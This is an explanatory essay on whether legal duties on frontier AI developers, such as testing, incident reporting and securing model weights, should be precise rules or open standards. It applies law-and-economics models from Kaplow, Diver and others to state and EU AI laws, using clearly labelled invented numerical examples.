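# Rules versus standards: how precise should legal duties on frontier AI developers be?

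## What rules and standards are, and which duties AI developers face

Rules and standards are two forms of legal command. The lawmaker fixes the content of a rule before people act, so whoever judges a case only has to establish the facts. Under a standard, such as "take reasonable care", whoever judges the case must also decide what the law required. Nearly every field of law uses both, and lawyers were debating which to use long before computers existed.

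Lawmakers have recently faced this choice again in regulating the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which American state laws call frontier developers. California enacted a law on them in September 2025, and Illinois became the third state to do so in July 2026, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act contains comparable duties. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework by the start of September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). For each duty, the drafters of these laws had to decide whether to specify what a developer must do or to state an aim and leave the rest to later judgement.

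The best-known example of the difference comes from the legal economist Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour on expressways is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Under the rule, a legislature or highways department has already decided how fast is too fast, so a driver need only check the speedometer and a court need only determine how fast the car was going. Under the standard, the driver has to guess whether a court would consider 62 miles per hour excessive on a wet evening, and the court has to decide what counted as excessive before it can tell whether the driver broke the law.

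Pure rules and pure standards are rare, so it is better to think of them as the ends of a range. A legislature can add a residual clause to a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour that also forbids driving faster than the weather allows. It can also write a presumptive rule, under which any speed above 55 counts as excessive unless the driver proves that it was safe. Even a standard that only prohibits excessive speed has some fixed content, since no driver seriously doubts that 140 is excessive. Later rulings add more fixed content. Once courts have held several times that 70 is too fast on a particular stretch of road, drivers there face something close to a rule.

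AI statutes contain such mixtures too. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of certain risk assessments every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the legislation database AGORA). The three-month interval is a rule, but the option of another "reasonable" schedule makes it a default.

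Policy papers often call a standard in this sense a "principle". Engineers use "standard" for a detailed specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Once a law makes such a specification binding, it works much more like a rule, so "technical standard" is a clearer name for it.

### Timing and complexity

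People often assume that rules are simple and standards subtle. An example from aviation helps to pull the two ideas apart. In 1959 the US Federal Aviation Administration barred anyone who had reached a sixtieth birthday from piloting commercial flights. The law professor Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 article, set that provision beside two other ways of deciding who may fly:

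- Nobody may pilot a commercial airplane after turning 60.
- Nobody may pilot a commercial airplane who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may pilot a commercial airplane who falls into one of a long list of categories, set out in tables that combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other measures.

The age limit and the tables are both rules, because each fixes before take-off exactly who must stay on the ground. They differ only in complexity. The ban on unreasonable risk is a standard. It is short and easy to remember, but Diver pointed out that the single judgement it seems to require may depend on as many subsidiary questions as the tables contain. A standard can also be simple to apply. A ban on pilots who are "too old to fly safely" would leave the cut-off open until the hearing, but the tribunal could consider only the pilot's age.

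When a law's content is set and how detailed that content is can vary separately, and Kaplow made this distinction central to the economic analysis of rules and standards. The distinction answers the common complaint that rules are crude. Critics who make it are usually comparing a simple rule with a complex standard, and they are objecting to the simplicity. A law that named forty safety tests and set a pass mark for each would be detailed, but it would still be a rule.

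The complaint does point to a real defect, which has two halves. A law is over-inclusive when it catches conduct that its purpose would spare, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that its purpose would catch. To apply either word one needs a statement of the purpose, and Diver supplied one for the pilots. They should retire when the risk of an accident, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Write *p* for the probability of an accident, *L* for the harm and *C* for the cost of replacement, and the purpose is to ground a pilot when

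*p* × *L* > *C*.

The age limit is over-inclusive because it grounds healthy, experienced 61-year-old pilots for whom *p* × *L* is well below *C*. It is under-inclusive if it lets a 55-year-old pilot keep flying when failing eyesight puts *p* × *L* above *C*.

Diver doubted that the ban on unreasonable risk would avoid both faults in practice, even though its words nearly restate its purpose. The two match only if everyone reads "unreasonable" as "doing more harm than good", and a vague word invites other readings. A medical examiner who dreads a crash will ground too many pilots, and one who has known the pilots for years may ground too few. A more precise text, such as the age limit, may replace the examiners' differing mistakes, which Diver called errors of misapplication, with a single drafting mistake that affects everyone, which he called an error of misspecification.

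Diver named three qualities that a drafter wants in a legal text. A text is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone in the relevant community accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a real case without excessive effort, and congruent if the results fit its purpose. (AI laws use "transparency" differently, to mean the disclosure of information.) Diver also sketched a way to measure these qualities. A researcher would give hypothetical cases to a sample of the people the law addresses. The share of answers that matched the lawmaker's would measure congruence, the agreement among respondents would measure transparency, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Diver thought these measures were expensive proxies, but they show that the qualities are in principle matters of fact. They also show that clarity depends on the readers as well as the words.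 If every pilot and examiner understood "unreasonable risk" as "older than 60", the standard would be as transparent as the age limit.

Diver's attempts to repair the age limit suggest that it is hard to draft a rule that has all three. He tried exempting robust pilots over 60, but each version of the exemption brought back one of the earlier problems. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" is vague. An exemption for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. An exemption that depends on the full medical tables is hard to use. Adding detail to a vague standard doesn't work much better. A drafter can tell examiners to weigh age, physical condition, alertness and skill when they judge what is unreasonable, but the list adds little clarity if nobody knows how much each factor counts.

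### Who fills in the content

Courts and agencies both apply rules as well as standards. A traffic court applies a rule whenever it hears a speeding case, and agencies have often worked with very loose standards. Diver's article opens with two examples of such agencies. An Oregon judge forbade a liquor licensing board to refuse further applications until it had written rules to give some substance to its "public interest" test. Congressional staff attacked the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who charters national banks, for relying on vague standards.

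An agency can also change the form of a law it did not write. If a legislature bans excessive speed and a highways agency then publishes a limit for each road, the standard becomes a rule before anyone drives.

The regulated company can even write the content of its own duty. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety document. As with any rule, the content exists before the conduct it governs, but the legislature did not choose it. Whether this works depends a good deal on how precisely the company writes the document.

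### The duties in frontier AI laws

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds much the same obligations in the California, New York and EU laws, among them risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. With two additions, the question of coverage and the general duty of care, the debate over form concerns six items:

- Who is covered: the law has to pick out the developers it binds, for instance by the amount of computation they used to train a model, or by their revenue.
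- Publishing a framework: the developer publishes a frontier AI framework, its own account of how it assesses and manages severe risks, and follows it.
- Testing for dangerous capabilities: the developer finds out whether a model could, say, give expert-level help in making a biological weapon.
- Securing model weights: the developer protects the learned numbers that make up a model, since a thief who copies them has the model.
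- Reporting incidents: the developer informs the authorities of serious events, such as a loss of control over a model that leaves someone injured.
- Taking reasonable care: the developer takes the precautions that a sensible developer would take against severe harm, whatever those turn out to be.

Not all of these duties are in force in the same way. California regulates testing and the security of weights mostly through the framework. A large developer must describe its approach to each and then follow it, but the statute doesn't require any particular test or security measure. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included a duty of reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then convened an expert working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 mentions "due care" only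 in the legislature's opening findings, which are not binding, though ordinary negligence law requires reasonable care of AI companies as it does of everyone else. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the other laws do not.

Incident reporting shows most plainly how one duty can be written as either a rule or a standard, because California's SB 53 contains both versions. Its findings describe "timely" reporting as essential. If the legislature had made only that wording binding, the duty would have been a standard. The operative clause is a rule that requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. Illinois set the limit at 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Two legislatures with the same aim chose deadlines that differ by a factor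 of five, although both require a report within 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. A developer that reports an incident 11 days after discovering it would meet California's deadline but miss the Illinois one. If the law required only "timely" reporting, the developer would not know whether it had complied until a regulator or a court decided.

Applying the 15-day limit also depends on other words in the statute. The clock starts only when the developer *discovers* the incident, and only if the event fits the statutory definition of a critical safety incident. A statute can set an exact deadline but leave open what developers must report, or do the reverse. Diver noticed the same unevenness in older law, where legislatures tend to define offences precisely and leave the punishment loose, and concluded that the right degree of precision varies from provision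 to provision. The choice between rules and standards in AI law therefore has to be made for each duty, and sometimes for each clause.

Toner and Fist summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023 and judged that duties to give the government information were ready to enact. They thought it was too early to write particular model tests into law, because no agreed set of tests existed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still defended mandatory disclosure as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

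Five factors bear on the choice between a rule and a standard for any given duty. Promulgation cost is what the lawmaker spends to work out and enact the content of the law. Frequency is how often the regulated conduct recurs. Heterogeneity is how much the regulated firms, or their acts, differ in ways that matter to what the law should require. Compliance predictability is how cheaply and reliably a firm can tell in advance whether a planned action is lawful. Loophole-seeking is changing conduct to satisfy a law's wording while defeating its purpose. Toner and Fist give an example from American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many customers have responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones.

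## When a rule costs less than a standard: the economic model

A lawmaker pays once to work out a rule in advance. A standard avoids that expense, but the people it governs must pay for advice on what it probably requires, and courts must pay to decide what it did require. A rule is therefore cheaper when the total savings on advice and enforcement, across every occasion the law applies, exceed the initial expense. Legal economists took about two decades to develop this idea into a formal model.

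*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) gave an early account of the costs and benefits of precise law. Nine years later, Diver borrowed loosely from its classification and grouped the effects of precise wording under four questions: how many people comply, how often the law catches the wrong conduct, what the law costs to make, and what it costs to apply. Precision can improve some of these outcomes and worsen others. A clear text is easier to obey and enforce, but clear provisions can pile up until people cannot find the one that applies to them. Precise law also costs more to make, because someone has to gather evidence about its effects and get the other lawmakers to agree. Legislators who disagree about the right number can still all vote for the word "reasonable", so Diver expected legislatures and multi-member commissions to favour vague wording.

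How much each heading matters depends on the law. Diver expected clear wording for offences that are easy to conceal, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and in agencies with crowded dockets. Lawmakers have more reason to want a flexible or intricate law where a wrong classification does great damage, as in death penalty cases. Diver's ideal regulator would estimate all of this for each possible wording and choose the one with the greatest net benefit. This is sensible, but Diver gives no condition under which a rule is worth its extra cost.

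### Enactment, advice and enforcement

In 1992, Kaplow gave a condition for when a rule costs less than a standard. His model has three stages. First, the lawmaker enacts a law, either as a rule or as a standard. Each person it governs then decides whether to pay for advice about it, and acts with more or less care. If the act causes harm, an enforcement case follows and a court applies the law. Advice here includes technical studies as well as legal advice, since a company facing a standard may need its own studies to predict what a court would consider adequate.

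The model uses these quantities:

- *k* is the extra cost of enacting the law as a rule.
- *c* is the extra cost, for each actor, of getting advice on a standard.
- *e* is the extra cost of enforcing a standard in a single case.
- *n* is the number of actors. If each of them acts more than once, it is the number of separate decisions.
- *p* is the chance that an act causes harm and so leads to a case. It depends on how much care the actor takes.
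- *I* is the value of being informed, meaning what an actor saves on average by knowing the law's content before choosing precautions.

The value of being informed is the least obvious of these, and an example with invented numbers illustrates it. Half of all new AI models need an extended test for biological risks, which costs $1 million and averts $3 million of expected harm. The other half do not need it. The law requires the test only for the models that need it, and developers pay for any harm they cause. A developer who doesn't know which models those are will test all of them, because the test averts $1.5 million of harm on average, more than it costs. A developer who does know will test half of them, at an average cost of $0.5 million per model. Being informed therefore saves $0.5 million per model, and the developer will buy advice if it costs less than that.

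If advice costs more than *I* under either form of law, nobody takes it. People then behave in the same way under a rule and a standard, because they don't know the content of either. The only thing a rule saves is some of the cost of enforcement. Writing *x*ᵤ for the care that uninformed people take, a rule costs more overall when

*k* > *n* × *p*(*x*ᵤ) × *e*.

Here *n* × *p*(*x*ᵤ) is the expected number of cases. If this number is small and courts can decide the cases cheaply, the lawmaker should not spend much on working out the answer in advance.

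If advice is worth buying even on a standard, everybody takes it. Behaviour is again the same under both forms, this time because everyone knows the content. A rule now saves each actor *c* as well as making enforcement cheaper, so it costs more overall only when

*k* > *n* × *c* + *n* × *p* × *e*,

where *p* is the chance of harm when people take informed care.

It may also happen that people find advice worth its price under a rule but not under a standard. In the testing illustration, this would be so if advice cost $0.3 million on a rule and $0.6 million on a standard, since *I* lies between the two. The form of the law then changes what people do. Write *a* for the price of advice on a rule, *x*ᵢ for informed care, and *E* for the cost of enforcing a rule in one case. A rule costs more overall when

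*k* > *n* × (*I* − *a*) + *n* × [*p*(*x*ᵤ) × (*E* + *e*) − *p*(*x*ᵢ) × *E*].

The term with *I* is the gain from better-chosen precautions, less the price of the advice. The term in square brackets is the change in expected enforcement costs. It can be negative, because some people who learn that their conduct is fairly harmless will rightly take less care and have more minor accidents. In the illustration, the gain is $0.2 million per model, all from skipping needless tests. Uninformed developers could also test too little. If the test averted only $1.8 million of harm in the models that need it, they would expect a benefit of $0.9 million from a $1 million test and would test nothing. A rule would then lead them to test the dangerous half of the models.

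In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, the law professor Eric Posner, son of Ehrlich's co-author, points out that some people will find out what the law requires whether it is a rule or a standard, some only if it is a rule, and some in neither case. The lawmaker therefore needs to know the size of each group. Frontier developers probably belong mostly to the first, because they have legal departments and a wrong guess about a major release could cost them a great deal.

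### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented too. A legislature is deciding whether to specify the tests that a developer must run before releasing a model, or to require "adequate" testing. Specifying the tests would cost $20 million more (*k*). Under the standard, each release decision would need an extra $0.3 million of advice (*c*), each court case would cost an extra $2 million (*e*), and 2% of releases would lead to a case (*p*). Ten developers each make six similar release decisions a year, and the specified tests would stay useful for three years, so *n* is 10 × 6 × 3 = 180. If everyone takes advice, the rule saves

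180 × $0.3m + 180 × 0.02 × $2m = $54m + $7.2m = $61.2m.

That is about three times the cost of working out the rule, so the rule is cheaper. The answer changes, however, with the number of decisions that the rule can usefully govern:

| Situation | *n* | Savings from the rule | Extra cost of the rule | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions alike, rule lasts three years | 180 | $61.2m | $20m | Rule |
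| Only a tenth of the decisions alike | 18 | $6.12m | $20m | Standard |
| All decisions alike, rule obsolete after one year | 60 | $20.4m | $20m | About even |

Each decision contributes $0.34 million to the savings, so the rule breaks even at about 59 decisions.

Heterogeneity lowers *n* because *n* counts only the decisions that the same answer suits. If the 180 releases fell into ten equal groups that each needed a different set of tests, ten rules at $20 million each would cost $200 million and save only $61.2 million. Kaplow's (1997) encyclopedia survey, *General Characteristics of Rules*, uses waste disposal as an example. Dry-cleaning and automotive fluids call for a rule because many small businesses handle them and few could work out the environmental effects themselves. Rules on how to dispose of every rarely used chemical would mostly cover situations that never arise.

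A law can use a rule for common conduct and a standard for uncommon conduct. Suppose half of the 180 releases are of one familiar kind and the other half have little in common. A rule for the familiar kind would save 90 × $0.34m = $30.6m, more than the rule costs.

Obsolescence lowers *n* by shortening the period in which the rule is useful. AEI's argument that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules is a claim that *n* is small. The claim is reasonable but leaves out revision. If the legislature could update its tests for $5 million a year, it would spend $30 million over the three years to save $61.2 million. As Kaplow notes, tax codes work like this, with detailed rules that legislatures amend often. If every update needed a new $20 million study, the rule would cost $60 million and its advantage would almost vanish. The rule's advantage therefore depends a good deal on who can revise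 it and how cheaply.

Rapid change makes a standard more expensive too. Courts can adapt a standard to new circumstances without anyone amending it, but the people it governs have to predict how the courts will do so. If that raised the extra cost of advice from $0.3 million to $0.5 million per decision, even a rule that lasted only one year would save $32.4 million.

The example's weakest assumption is probably that developers pay for fresh advice on every release. Reusing advice lowers the *n* that multiplies *c*. If each of the ten developers took advice once a year and relied on it for all six releases, they would buy advice 30 times instead of 180. The rule would then save only $9 million on advice and $7.2 million on enforcement, so the standard would be cheaper. Reuse is quite likely among a few large companies with permanent compliance teams, and *c* may also fall as AI systems take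 over some of the compliance work.

The assumption that everyone takes advice also favours the rule. If nobody did, and the chance of harm stayed at 2%, the rule would save only the $7.2 million in enforcement costs, and it would take 500 decisions to justify the outlay. If developers would take advice only under a rule, the saving falls between these two cases. They skip advice on a standard because it costs more than it is worth to them, so their gain from a rule, leaving enforcement aside, must be less than *c*. If that gain is $0.2 million, as in the testing illustration, the rule would save 180 × $0.2m + $7.2m = $43.2m.

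### Frequent conduct and rare lawsuits

In the main version of the example, 180 decisions lead to only three or four court cases in three years, but so few cases don't show that a rule is unnecessary. Of the $61.2 million, $54 million comes from advice, and developers would save that amount even if no case reached a court.

Kaplow therefore warns against using reported cases to measure how often conduct recurs. Lawsuits may be few because harm is unlikely or undetected, because the parties settle, or because a good rule lets large numbers of people comply at little cost. A large number of lawsuits can also mislead, since some of the many negligence disputes that courts hear arise from situations so unusual that nobody would have thought of writing a rule for them. Serious AI accidents may well be rare and unlike one another even if the release decisions that precede them are frequent and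 fairly similar.

Diver compared two American programmes with very different caseloads. The Comptroller of the Currency received about 120 formal applications for national bank charters a year during the 1970s. Until 1976 the published policy listed five factors, such as the bank's earning prospects and the "convenience and needs" of the community, without indicating their weights. Diver thought this vagueness was rational because a new bank's prospects depended on local market conditions, a small central office made the decisions informally, and staff economists' attempts to build a better predictive model had gone badly.

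In 1978 the Social Security Administration adopted a grid for deciding a large share of disability claims. It sorts claimants by physical capacity, age, education and work experience, and specifies for each combination whether the person is disabled. The disability programme received 1.23 million applications in 1981, and requests for hearings had more than doubled in seven years, to 281,700. Officers in fifty state agencies made the initial decisions, and about seven hundred independent-minded administrative judges heard the appeals. Diver judged the grid a good investment because so many officials would otherwise have had to justify their decisions one by one, and because the administration could hardly correct inconsistent decisions without clear criteria.

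In volume, the 60 releases a year in the worked example are much closer to bank charters than to disability claims. But the cost of guidance mattered little in either of Diver's cases, because chartering criteria mainly help an official select applicants, and people don't plan around the disability grid before they become disabled. The savings from precision had to come mostly from processing cases, which requires a large caseload. A duty to test AI models is meant to change what developers do before release, so they need to know what it requires while they are planning. Savings on guidance alone can therefore cover the cost of writing a rule, even with far fewer decisions.

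### Precedent

The conditions above assume that each court must decide afresh what a standard requires. In practice, as Kaplow notes, precedent turns a standard at least partly into a rule. This makes standards more attractive, because deciding what they require can wait until somebody needs to know.

The worked example gives a rough idea of what it costs to wait for a court to set a precedent. If each release has a 2% chance of leading to a case, the first case would arrive on average after about 50 releases, or ten months. Developers would by then have spent an extra $15 million on advice. If the court then settled which tests are adequate, and this took as much work as it would have taken the legislature, that would add another $20 million. The total of about $35 million is well below the $61.2 million cost of a standard without precedent, but above the $20 million cost of a rule enacted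 at the start. Waiting looks much better when only 18 decisions are alike, because there is then about a 70% chance that no case arises in the three years and nobody has to settle which tests are adequate.

Kaplow grants that waiting might also let the legal system learn something, but doubts that this happens very often. Courts announce many precedents with little more information than existed when the question first came up, and a lawsuit supplies the facts of one case, while a study could have examined many. If research could answer an important question that has been open for years, it is hard to see why everyone should wait for an accident. The argument for waiting is stronger than usual for AI because testing methods are still developing. But that learning comes from researchers and developers, and a legislature or agency could use their findings without waiting for a lawsuit.

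Precedent does not accumulate automatically, either. Diver found that almost no case law on bank charters had developed, because successive Comptrollers gave little or no explanation for their decisions. If developers settled their cases privately, or if a regulator closed its investigations without publishing reasons, a standard of adequate testing could be as uncertain after ten years as when it was adopted.

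Less formal statements can have some of the same effects. If everyone knows that courts are likely to rely on a recent government study of which chemicals are dangerous, Kaplow counts the law as nearly a rule, even if the statute only mentions "hazardous" substances. The costs depend on how much of the law's content people can find out in advance. An agency that published the tests it considered adequate could therefore give developers much of the benefit of a rule, even if the statute only required reasonable care.

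### Why rules need not be cruder than standards

The formulas compare a rule and a standard with equally detailed content. Kaplow rejects the assumption, made by critics who call rules crude, that a court applying a standard will consider everything. In an ordinary negligence dispute with modest stakes, the parties do not commission a series of expert studies and the judge does not spend months on the case. Tax codes and many safety regulations draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what tax or precautions were appropriate.

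A rule may well end up subtler than a standard because lawmakers decide for many cases at once and can spread the cost of working out the rule's content across them. A $20 million study spread over 180 releases costs about $111,000 per release, which a legislature might well think worthwhile. A court deciding about one release would have no reason to spend $20 million on getting the answer exactly right, unless it expected its ruling to govern many others.

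A court's fine distinctions affect conduct only if people could have predicted them. Suppose a judge holds, after weeks of expert evidence, that a developer should have run one variant of a test and not another. The ruling may be correct, but if nobody could have foreseen it, it did not improve the release in question. A somewhat cruder rule that developers knew in advance could have prevented more harm.

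Detail also has costs, but they fall mostly on people who choose to bear them. Kaplow imagines a complicated set of rules on the routes that vehicles carrying hazardous substances may take. Most drivers never carry these substances and will ignore the rules. The companies that carry them regularly will learn the rules, and their driving is what the law most needs to influence. High spending on compliance therefore does not prove that a law is too detailed, since it may mean that many firms find the details worth learning.

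The disability grid also suggests that a detailed rule can limit how serious its mistakes are. Diver conceded that the grid must misclassify some claimants but, citing work by the law professor Jerry Mashaw, argued that the errors cluster near the boundary between disabled and not disabled. Refusing benefits to someone who could perhaps work does less damage than refusing them to someone who is immobile. The grid also leaves a few judgements to officials, such as how severe an impairment is, which helps them avoid absurd results. Drafters of AI testing rules could do the same, setting fixed requirements for most models and leaving unusual ones to officials' judgement.

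### Whether a legislature can do the calculation

Posner doubts that lawmakers could ever have all the information this calculation needs. To choose between a rule and a standard, they must estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, the harm an accident would cause, and the chance of an accident when people are informed and when they are not. If they held hearings thorough enough to learn all this, they would also learn what the law ought to require, and might as well enact a rule. If they considered narrower hearings, they would first have to decide whether the hearings were worth holding, then whether that question was worth studying, and so on without end.

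Posner does not think this objection is fatal to the economic analysis of law in general, and he accepts that a model can usefully draw attention to things nobody can measure exactly. The objection does have force here, because the calculation is meant to reduce the cost of lawmaking. But the two kinds of knowledge are less closely connected than the objection implies. A legislature can find out roughly how many models developers release each year, and whether the releases resemble one another, without knowing which biological tests work. Rough figures are sometimes enough. In the main version of the worked example, *k* could triple and the rule would still be slightly cheaper. When the rule lasts only one year, the rule and the standard are so close in cost that no realistic estimate could show which is cheaper, and the legislature should decide on other grounds.

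The model is weaker as a description of what lawmakers do. Posner observes that legislatures mostly imitate earlier statutes and that courts reason from earlier cases, with little sign that either weighs the costs in the model. Diver gives the example of the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which seems to have chosen badly. It decided a huge number of applications from visitors who wanted to stay permanently, partly by using a list of favourable and adverse factors without definitions or weights. One study found that it eventually reversed more than 90% of the refusals that applicants appealed. In 1979 it proposed a modest rule that would have required approval where there were no adverse factors. It withdrew the proposal in 1981, saying that nobody could foresee every relevant factor. Some of its officials had also feared more litigation. Diver thought that clearer criteria would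 have saved effort on all sides.

This may be partly because regulators care more about their own costs than about those of the people they regulate, a possibility Kaplow notes. In the worked example, the state would pay $20 million for the rule. The rule would save the state at most $7.2 million, the full extra cost of enforcing a standard, but it would save developers $54 million. A legislature that looked only at its own budget would therefore choose the standard, although the rule is much cheaper for society as a whole.

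### What the model assumes away

The most important assumption is that the right content is the same for a rule and a standard, and that a lawmaker can discover it beforehand as well as a court can afterwards. This is roughly true for speed limits. It is doubtful for AI testing, because the experts in Toner and Fist's workshops had no agreed set of tests to recommend. If the rule gets the content wrong, its errors multiply with *n* just as its savings do. The savings in the worked example are $0.34 million per decision. Suppose badly chosen tests forced one release in ten through a useless procedure costing $4 million. The average loss would be $0.4 million per decision, and the rule would be the worse choice however many releases it governed.

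The airline pilots' age limit shows how a rule's savings and mistakes can grow together. According to Diver, the aviation authorities expected only 80 pilots to reach 60 by 1962, but by the 1980s between 500 and 1,000 were doing so every year. The limit therefore saved more by avoiding individual hearings, but it also grounded more healthy pilots, each of whom cost an estimated $250,000 to replace. Diver still favoured the limit, but only because no available medical test predicted incapacity well enough to take its place. High frequency is a reason to have a rule only if the rule's mistakes cost less per case than the advice and litigation it saves.

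The simple version also assumes that all actors face the same chance of harm, pay the same price for advice and gain the same amount from it. In reality, a company with its own biosecurity team and one that has to hire consultants would have quite different values of *c*, and a lawmaker who used the average might choose a form that suited neither. The simple version also leaves out what companies know that the lawmaker doesn't, and companies' efforts to find loopholes.

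The model assumes that courts are unbiased, meaning they apply the law correctly or at least make no predictable errors. Under a standard, developers who expected courts to be too harsh after an accident would take too much care, and those who expected leniency would take too little. A precise rule gives courts less room to be too harsh or too lenient, but it doesn't correct bias in the legislature that wrote it.

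Finally, the model assumes that companies can pay for the harm they cause, so a developer values information and precautions at what they are worth to society. Kaplow shows that private and social incentives to become informed coincide in the simplest case, where the law makes people pay for all the harm they do, whether or not they were careless. These incentives diverge when harm is catastrophic, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A company worth $10 billion with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage faces an expected loss of $10 million, while the expected loss to society is $100 million. If the only sanction is paying damages afterwards, the company will buy too little advice and take too little care under either a rule or a standard.

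A lawmaker can respond by requiring approval before release, as with a licence. The choice between a rule and a standard then matters less, because even an official who applies a vague standard decides before the model can do any damage. The lawmaker still has to choose whether to settle the criteria once for a whole class of models or leave them to be argued over with every application. Settling them once is more useful the more often similar applications arrive.

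## How uncertainty, hidden information and loophole-seeking change the result

No lawyer can say for certain what a court will think of "adequate testing" in three years' time, but Kaplow's formulas treat a standard much like a rule that costs more to look up. Lawmakers also depend on companies for much of their information, and companies adapt their conduct to the wording of the law. Economists and lawyers have studied each of these complications, and their results do not all favour the same form of law.

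### An uncertain line

Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) showed that a vague law can make companies take either too much care or too little. (Later writers usually cite their 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.) The company in their model is indifferent to risk and knows only roughly how much care a court will demand. If the court decides that the company took too little care, the company pays for all the harm. Otherwise it pays nothing.

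When the legal standard of care is certain and set at the right level, the company does exactly what the law requires. Uncertainty adds two opposing incentives. A company that may escape liability expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes, so it has less reason to be careful. But more care also improves its chance of escaping liability, which is a reason to be extra careful.

Suppose a developer already tests as much as it should, in the sense that another week of tests would cost exactly as much as the harm it averts. Write *F* for the chance that a court would find the present amount of testing inadequate, and Δ*F* for the amount by which another week would reduce that chance. Write Δ*L* for the expected harm the week would avert and *L* for the expected harm that would remain. The developer will test too much if

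Δ*F* × *L* > (1 − *F*) × Δ*L*

and too little if the left side is smaller.

In an invented example, the extra week of testing costs $1 million and reduces expected harm from $11 million to $10 million, and *F* is 50%. If courts' views cluster closely around the present amount of testing, the extra week might reduce the chance of liability to 40%. Expected damages would fall from $5.5 million to $4 million, so the developer would pay for the week. If courts' views are so scattered that the week reduces the chance only to 48%, expected damages fall to $4.8 million. The week then saves $0.7 million but costs $1 million, so the developer will skip it and will be inclined to cut some of the tests it already runs.

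Calfee and Craswell show that over-compliance is quite likely even when courts are as likely to demand too little care as too much. Under-compliance is most likely when the right amount of care would remove nearly all the risk, because little liability is then left to escape.

Companies therefore tend to be overcautious when a duty is mildly vague and careless when it is extremely vague. A duty to test AI adequately is probably closer to the extreme at present, because experts have not agreed on a set of tests that could bring courts' views together. The European Commission may have begun to change this by publishing a voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations worldwide. If courts elsewhere used the Code as a benchmark, developers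 would have more reason to exceed it.

Raising penalties to make up for patchy enforcement can make overcaution worse. The traditional advice is to double damages if half of offenders escape. In the example with clustered courts, doubling would raise the saving from the extra week to $3 million and increase over-testing. The right multiplier there is two-thirds. Doubling does work if offenders pay only for the harm beyond what they would have caused by complying. A slight violation then incurs almost no damages, so there is no reason for overcaution, and the multiplier only has to correct the temptation to take too little care.

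Overcaution also requires that the developer be able to pay the damages. If it could cover only a tenth of them, the extra week would save it just $150,000 even with clustered courts, so it would skip the week.

### Hidden costs

A regulator often doesn't know what a precaution would cost the companies it regulates. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) asked whether rules or standards work better in this situation. In their model, the regulator has to set one requirement for all companies. Under a standard, it first sees what precautions companies take in anticipation and then decides how much was enough, and companies that did too little have to retrofit.

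Their main numerical example can be restated in AI terms, with the figures multiplied by $10 million. A security measure brings the public $5 million of benefit for each developer that adopts it. It costs some developers $1 million and others $10 million, and each knows only its own cost. The regulator does not know what share of developers have low costs and considers every share equally likely. Adopting the measure late, or dropping it after adopting it, costs an extra $0.5 million.

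The best rule is to require nothing, because the average cost of $5.5 million exceeds the benefit. Under a standard, developers with low costs adopt the measure early and those with high costs wait, because each treats its own cost as a clue to everyone else's. A developer with low costs therefore expects the regulator to eventually require the measure. The regulator requires it of everyone if more than 55% of developers adopt early. Otherwise it requires nothing, and the early adopters drop the measure. Even after these changes of course, the standard yields an average net benefit of about $0.76 million per developer, compared with zero for the rule.

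The benefit falls to $0.46 million if middling shares are more likely than extreme ones, because the regulator then has less to learn. If changing course costs more than $1 million, the measure's cost to a low-cost developer, the regulator can no longer learn anything from early conduct, and the best rule does at least as well as the standard.

This assumes many small companies, none of which can affect the count. A single large company would behave strategically. Even a developer with low costs would hold back if doing so convinced the regulator that the measure was expensive. It could also exploit the cost of retrofitting. If adopting the measure late adds more than $4 million to its $1 million price, the total exceeds the $5 million benefit, and a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not require it. The developer can foresee this, so it does not adopt the measure early. A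 rule requiring the measure from the start would prevent this, and is the better choice if the developer probably has low costs.

A standard can still outperform a rule for a single company when changing course is expensive but not prohibitively so. Suppose changing course costs $2 million, and the developer is equally likely to have low or high costs. The regulator announces that it will demand the measure from a developer that holds back. The developer adopts the measure, the regulator relaxes the requirement, and only a developer with high costs then finds it worth spending $2 million to abandon the measure. The expected net benefit is $1 million, while the best rule still yields nothing. This outcome looks fragile because it depends on the regulator assuming that any developer that holds back is probably bluffing about its costs.

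Frontier AI is closer to the case of one large company than to that of many small ones. According to a policy brief from interface, a European think tank, the EU Code's safety and security obligations cover only models that pose "systemic risk", typically the most advanced on the market. If the handful of companies that make such models expect regulators to turn current practice into a legal minimum, each has a reason to keep its own safety practices modest.

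The model also requires the regulator to know how much good the precaution would do. Kotowski and colleagues concede that this may be very difficult even for bank capital, their own example. For AI, the benefit of a security measure or a test is probably harder to estimate than its cost.

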